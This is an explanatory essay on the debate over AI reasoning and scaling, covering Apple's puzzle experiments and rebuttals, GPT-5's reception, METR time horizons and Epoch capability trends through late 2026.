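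In another test, Apple's researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one. The result makes more sense if the models already knew the method and were failing to carry it out over hundreds of moves.

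The most awkward finding for defenders of the models is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few worked examples of them. That would fit Marcus's view that neural networks handle novelty poorly.

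### The output-limit objection

The paper spread quickly, often in exaggerated form. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes one enthusiast's summary that the models "just memorize patterns really well". The programmer Simon Willison was less impressed, describing the paper in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025) as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that language models get wrong. Marcus treated the paper as strong support for the view of neural networks he had argued since 1998.

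Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. It argued that the Tower of Hanoi test had measured how much a model could write rather than how well it could reason, because the list of moves doubles in length with each added disk and eventually exceeds the model's output limit.

At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks takes 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000. No model could have listed that solution, so it was a mistake to score it as a failure of reasoning. But eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and puzzles with up to 12 disks fit within the limit. The limit therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse around eight disks.

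Lawsen's first version obscured this gap by assuming that a model must write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. It also misstated its estimate of tokens per move. Lawsen corrected both errors in the revised version and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This could explain some of the short answers, but not wrong moves partway through, such as Claude's errors within the first 50 moves of the 12-disk puzzle.

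Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, though there were too few trials for a firm estimate. The result shows that the models knew the method, which is not very surprising because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model by itself when products such as ChatGPT give it tools for running code.

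Lawsen later said the comment had been a joke. In a passage reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen recalls that a researcher had found it no worse than many papers seriously submitted to conferences. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it an "error-ridden joke" and rejected it as a refutation. But one of its points was correct. The models scored zero on Apple's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

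### Follow-up experiments

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two disputed tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

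That second result is weaker than it looks. Cases that large need a boat that holds at least four, and with such a boat a simple routine works for any number of people. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Three pairs with a boat for two is a much smaller puzzle but takes more thought. The impossible cases inflated Apple's failure count, but they don't explain Claude's failure at three pairs.

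A small, constant error rate explains some of the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.7 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake will finish five disks about 91 percent of the time, eight disks 46 percent and ten disks 5 percent. This doesn't explain all of the collapse, because Claude sometimes failed at an earlier move on 12 disks than on 10.

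In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested whether catching small errors would let a system based on language models complete the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. They split the puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and gave each move to a fresh call to a language model, along with the current position and the strategy. For each move, they sampled several answers, discarded those that showed signs of a likely error, such as excessive length, and kept sampling until one answer led by enough votes. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

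This result partly supports both sides. It shows that a model's failure after a few hundred moves does not limit what people can build out of language models. But the researchers supplied the plan, and an ordinary program divided up the work and counted the votes, which makes the system a simple example of the neurosymbolic AI that Marcus favors.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small language models from scratch on artificial tasks, such as shifting every letter of a string along the alphabet or rotating the order of the letters. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps. They did very well on problems like those in training but badly on new combinations of the same operations, strings of a different length and reworded prompts. A little extra training on the new kind of problem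 restored their accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had learned more patterns without learning a general rule.

The experiment has a great advantage over Apple's because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data, but that data was very narrow. Large models train on a vast range of text, and supporters of scaling expect general methods to come from that variety. The experiment therefore shows that writing out steps does not by itself produce general reasoning, but it does not test whether broad pretraining does.

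### Reliability in 2026

The leading models of late 2026 rarely fail easy questions on a single attempt. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures how often they succeed on every attempt. It has 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The benchmark extends the idea behind GSM-Symbolic to repeated attempts and to images.

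The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on repeated attempts and on all the variants, the average for those five fell to 86 percent. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent. The weakest of the 18 scored about 80 points lower than it could with several tries.

Models therefore still show the kind of inconsistency that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported, but now mainly in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts in the spring of 2026. Everyday reliability on simple questions is probably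 higher than 86 percent.

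## The reception of GPT-5 and the skeptics' claims of vindication

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, two months after Apple's second paper. Many people had expected the model to settle the argument about scaling, and the skeptics thought it had done so in their favor.

### The promise and the launch

Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before, so the name alone led people to expect a big jump. Sam Altman raised expectations further by writing in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and by posting a picture of the Death Star from Star Wars just before the launch. On the launch livestream, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a "legitimate PhD level expert in anything". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence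 over all our previous models".

GPT-5 was several models. A fast model answered ordinary questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking handled harder ones, and a router selected between them. Subscribers to the most expensive plan could also use GPT-5 Pro, which reasoned for longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o.

Much of the GPT-5 launch went badly. The router broke for part of the first day, and Altman wrote the next day that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. At least two charts in OpenAI's presentation had bars that did not match their numbers. Thousands of users signed a petition to get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it. On the betting site Polymarket, the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75 to 14 percent within an hour. A week after the launch, Altman told reporters that the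 company had "totally screwed up" parts of the rollout.

The broken router and the missing models are weak evidence of how capable GPT-5 was. But experienced testers were lukewarm too. Wildeford's *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* reported a consensus that the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, noticed no real difference in mathematical work.

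### What the skeptics said it proved

Marcus's verdict on the product was fairly measured. On launch day, his *GPT-5 hot take* reported "good progress on many fronts" and good pricing, but no giant leap. He pointed out that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's set of grid puzzles. A few days later, his *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* called GPT-5 "not a terrible model" and said it got several of his test questions right. He also admitted that he had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would save the name for something remarkable.

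Writing in The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest argument about scaling. He summarizes it on his own site in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* By his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text. Some time after GPT-4, companies found that this no longer worked as well, and from the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but then progress faltered and the industry began tuning the cars it already had. In his view, models such as o1 and o3-mini did better on particular benchmarks without the large practical gains of earlier years. He wrote in the magazine that "no amount of tweaking" would turn a Camry into a Ferrari, and asked whether AI was already about as good as it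 would be for a while.

Marcus's most sweeping claim was that nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe that pure scaling would lead to AGI. GPT-5 broke the rules of chess and mislabeled the parts of a bicycle, which he took as signs that neural networks still could not generalize beyond their training data. He considered the Arizona State "mirage" paper bigger news than GPT-5, and wrote that it had found in "the latest, greatest models" the weakness he identified in 1998. He was wrong about the models, because the researchers had trained small ones from scratch.

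Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* that LLMs would not lead the way to AGI, though he thought AGI might arrive by other means in the next decade. In September he wrote in The New York Times that GPT-5 was a step forward but fell far short of the revolution many had expected, and he urged developers to borrow more from the cognitive sciences.

In the August essay, Marcus also explained what he meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." By this definition, models can hit a wall even while test scores rise and loss falls, as long as some kinds of error persist. The definition fitted GPT-5, but it would also fit almost any imperfect model.

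### How much compute went into GPT-5

Marcus told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the "central icon of the entire scaling approach". This was a natural assumption, given the name. Had OpenAI kept to its usual hundredfold increase, pretraining would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why a company would do this. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then the new methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the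 same overall performance while spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training.

The tenfold saving comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It measured how test scores rose with pretraining compute in one family of models, then used that trend to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was roughly ten times as much on three tests of science and mathematics. Epoch calls the figure a rough estimate because it rests on limited data and varies with the test.

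OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and computing power for the necessary experiments, while Anthropic was beating it at coding. Altman said OpenAI could have built "another giant model" that many people would want to use, but had too few chips to serve them all. It chose instead to make a smart model that was cheap to run.

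GPT-5 is therefore not evidence of what happens when a company scales up pretraining. GPT-4.5 was a much better test, and Epoch suspects that OpenAI once planned to call it GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but a disappointing reception, which gave the skeptics a stronger case than the release of GPT-5 in August.

Still, OpenAI put its limited compute into post-training because it expected higher returns there, which is close to Newport's account of why the industry changed course. Unlike Newport, Epoch expected the shift to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that within about a year it would no longer be a small part of the budget. Companies would then have to enlarge the whole training run again, and GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss did start falling quickly in early 2026, as one would expect after a return to larger runs, although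 better methods could have had the same effect.

### Whether a poor launch hid real progress

In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, and that the step up from o3 was modest. But he argued that a bad first impression was making people underrate GPT-5, the reverse of January 2025, when a cheap and appealing app had led them to overrate the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1. He said many had judged GPT-5 by the fast model when they should have tried GPT-5 Thinking.

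He also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people had already got used to most of the improvement by the time GPT-5 appeared. One commentator he quotes thought o3 should have been called GPT-5. Another, Peter Gostev, went back to the oldest version of GPT-4 still available and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. GPT-5 was a small advance over o3 but a large one over GPT-4. The skeptics' comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is valid only if GPT-5 is measured against GPT-4.

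### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is a way to compare models without relying on their names or on first impressions. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and says that skilled professionals were timed on most of them. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR runs it six times on every task and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

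GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* compares this with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record holder, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. The gain over o3 was about 50 percent in sixteen weeks. At that rate the horizon doubles every six and a half months, which is close to the seven months METR had found for models released since 2019, so GPT-5 continued an already fast trend.

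GPT-5 fell short of the most aggressive forecasts. A model's time horizon is much shorter if it must succeed 80 percent of the time, and GPT-5's was only 25 minutes at that rate, compared with 20 for the best earlier models. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, projected four hours by the end of 2025. tdko took the result as strong evidence against that projection, and Marcus was right that GPT-5 made AGI by 2027 look less likely.

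In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours, and judged the model to be on trend. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours, about seven times GPT-5's horizon. Newport had asked whether AI would stay roughly where it was, and within a year it had not, at least for software work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that measurement itself had become a problem by November 2026.

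A model with a two-hour time horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result, which Marcus cited in August 2025. This finding is a good reason to doubt that models are as useful at work as their scores suggest, but it doesn't explain why the scores kept rising.

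### When progress sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, which helps when individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. On this index, o3 scored 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November. Progress around GPT-5's release was therefore about 12 points a year, close to the faster trend.

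Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the result held on different measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted the performance of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The data were best described by giving reasoning models a separate line, which started higher and rose two to three times as steeply as the line for other models.

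The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed steady progress with no speed-up. It gives models unusual machine learning problems and five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task, but the benchmark also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

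Another reason the size of the speed-up is uncertain is that the ECI has no natural unit. Whether 10 points near the top represents the same gain as 10 points lower down depends on the statistical model behind it. The cause of the speed-up isn't entirely clear either. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, notes that the faster trend in time horizons seems to start in February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning already lie on it.

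In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, broke the ECI trend down by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later. If so, each company has sped up once, and the recent gains are weaker evidence that AI is now accelerating its own development.

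Strikingly for the 2024 debate, the company that sped up was OpenAI, whose base models were barely improving at predicting text during the same period.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan put the two kinds of measurement side by side in December 2026, using OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Faisal reports the values:

| OpenAI model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
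|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. That gain took eleven months, but would have taken more than three years at the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models without reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive Claude Sonnets with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

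Pretraining could slow down without AI progress slowing because reinforcement learning and the extra compute a reasoning model spends on each answer also contribute to the capability score. Someone who looked only at the loss column would miss these gains and conclude that OpenAI had been stuck for a year. Newport was right that companies had shifted to post-training because pretraining had become less rewarding, but he wrongly assumed that post-training could only make small improvements.

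GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o without being a reasoning model, so a larger pretraining run still improved ability. But o3 gained more than twice as much from a base model no better than GPT-4o's. Kaplan summarizes this by saying that a model's loss usually indicates a lower limit on its abilities but not an upper limit.

The table cannot settle the doubt that Patel's Skeptic raised in 2023, because reinforcement learning may only have drawn out abilities GPT-4o already had. That would affect how far the method can go, but the gain from 127 to 149 would still not be a slowdown.

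### The skeptics in 2026

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works, the approach he had long recommended over language models. Marcus defended his position partly by claiming the new systems' success for neurosymbolic AI. In July 2025, he argued that o3 and Grok 4 owed much of their improvement to tools for writing and running code. A code interpreter follows explicit symbolic rules, so he saw these systems as the kind he had advocated for decades.

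Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic AI had always been broad enough to include AlphaGo. But AlphaGo's designers built tree search into the system, whereas o3 is a language model that learned in training when to write a program and what to put in it. If a language model with access to a programming language counts as neurosymbolic, then almost any improvement in such models confirms Marcus's view, and his prediction that language models would stall rules out little. WeirdML fits his argument to some extent, since models have no outside tools there and progress did not accelerate. But tools can't explain everything, because the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 worked without them.

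The skeptics' other defense is economic, and by late 2026 it was their main one. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on November 13, Marcus (2026) notes that he warned in 2023 of a business with no lasting technical lead, falling prices and scarce profits. He cites the reported $10 billion cost of developing the Claude 5.5 family of models, studies that found little return for companies using AI, and a 29 percent fall in Nvidia's share price over six months. He also writes that the AI companies have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one subsidized quarter at Anthropic.

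His claims about the technology are more cautious than they were in 2025. He still calls the models unreliable and poor at following instructions, but he says they may be improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify trillions of dollars of investment. He also concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

If he is right about the money, investors paid too much, but that does not show that the models stopped improving. He himself attributes the missing profits to competitors using similar methods and undercutting each other on price, which can happen just as easily when all their models are improving quickly.
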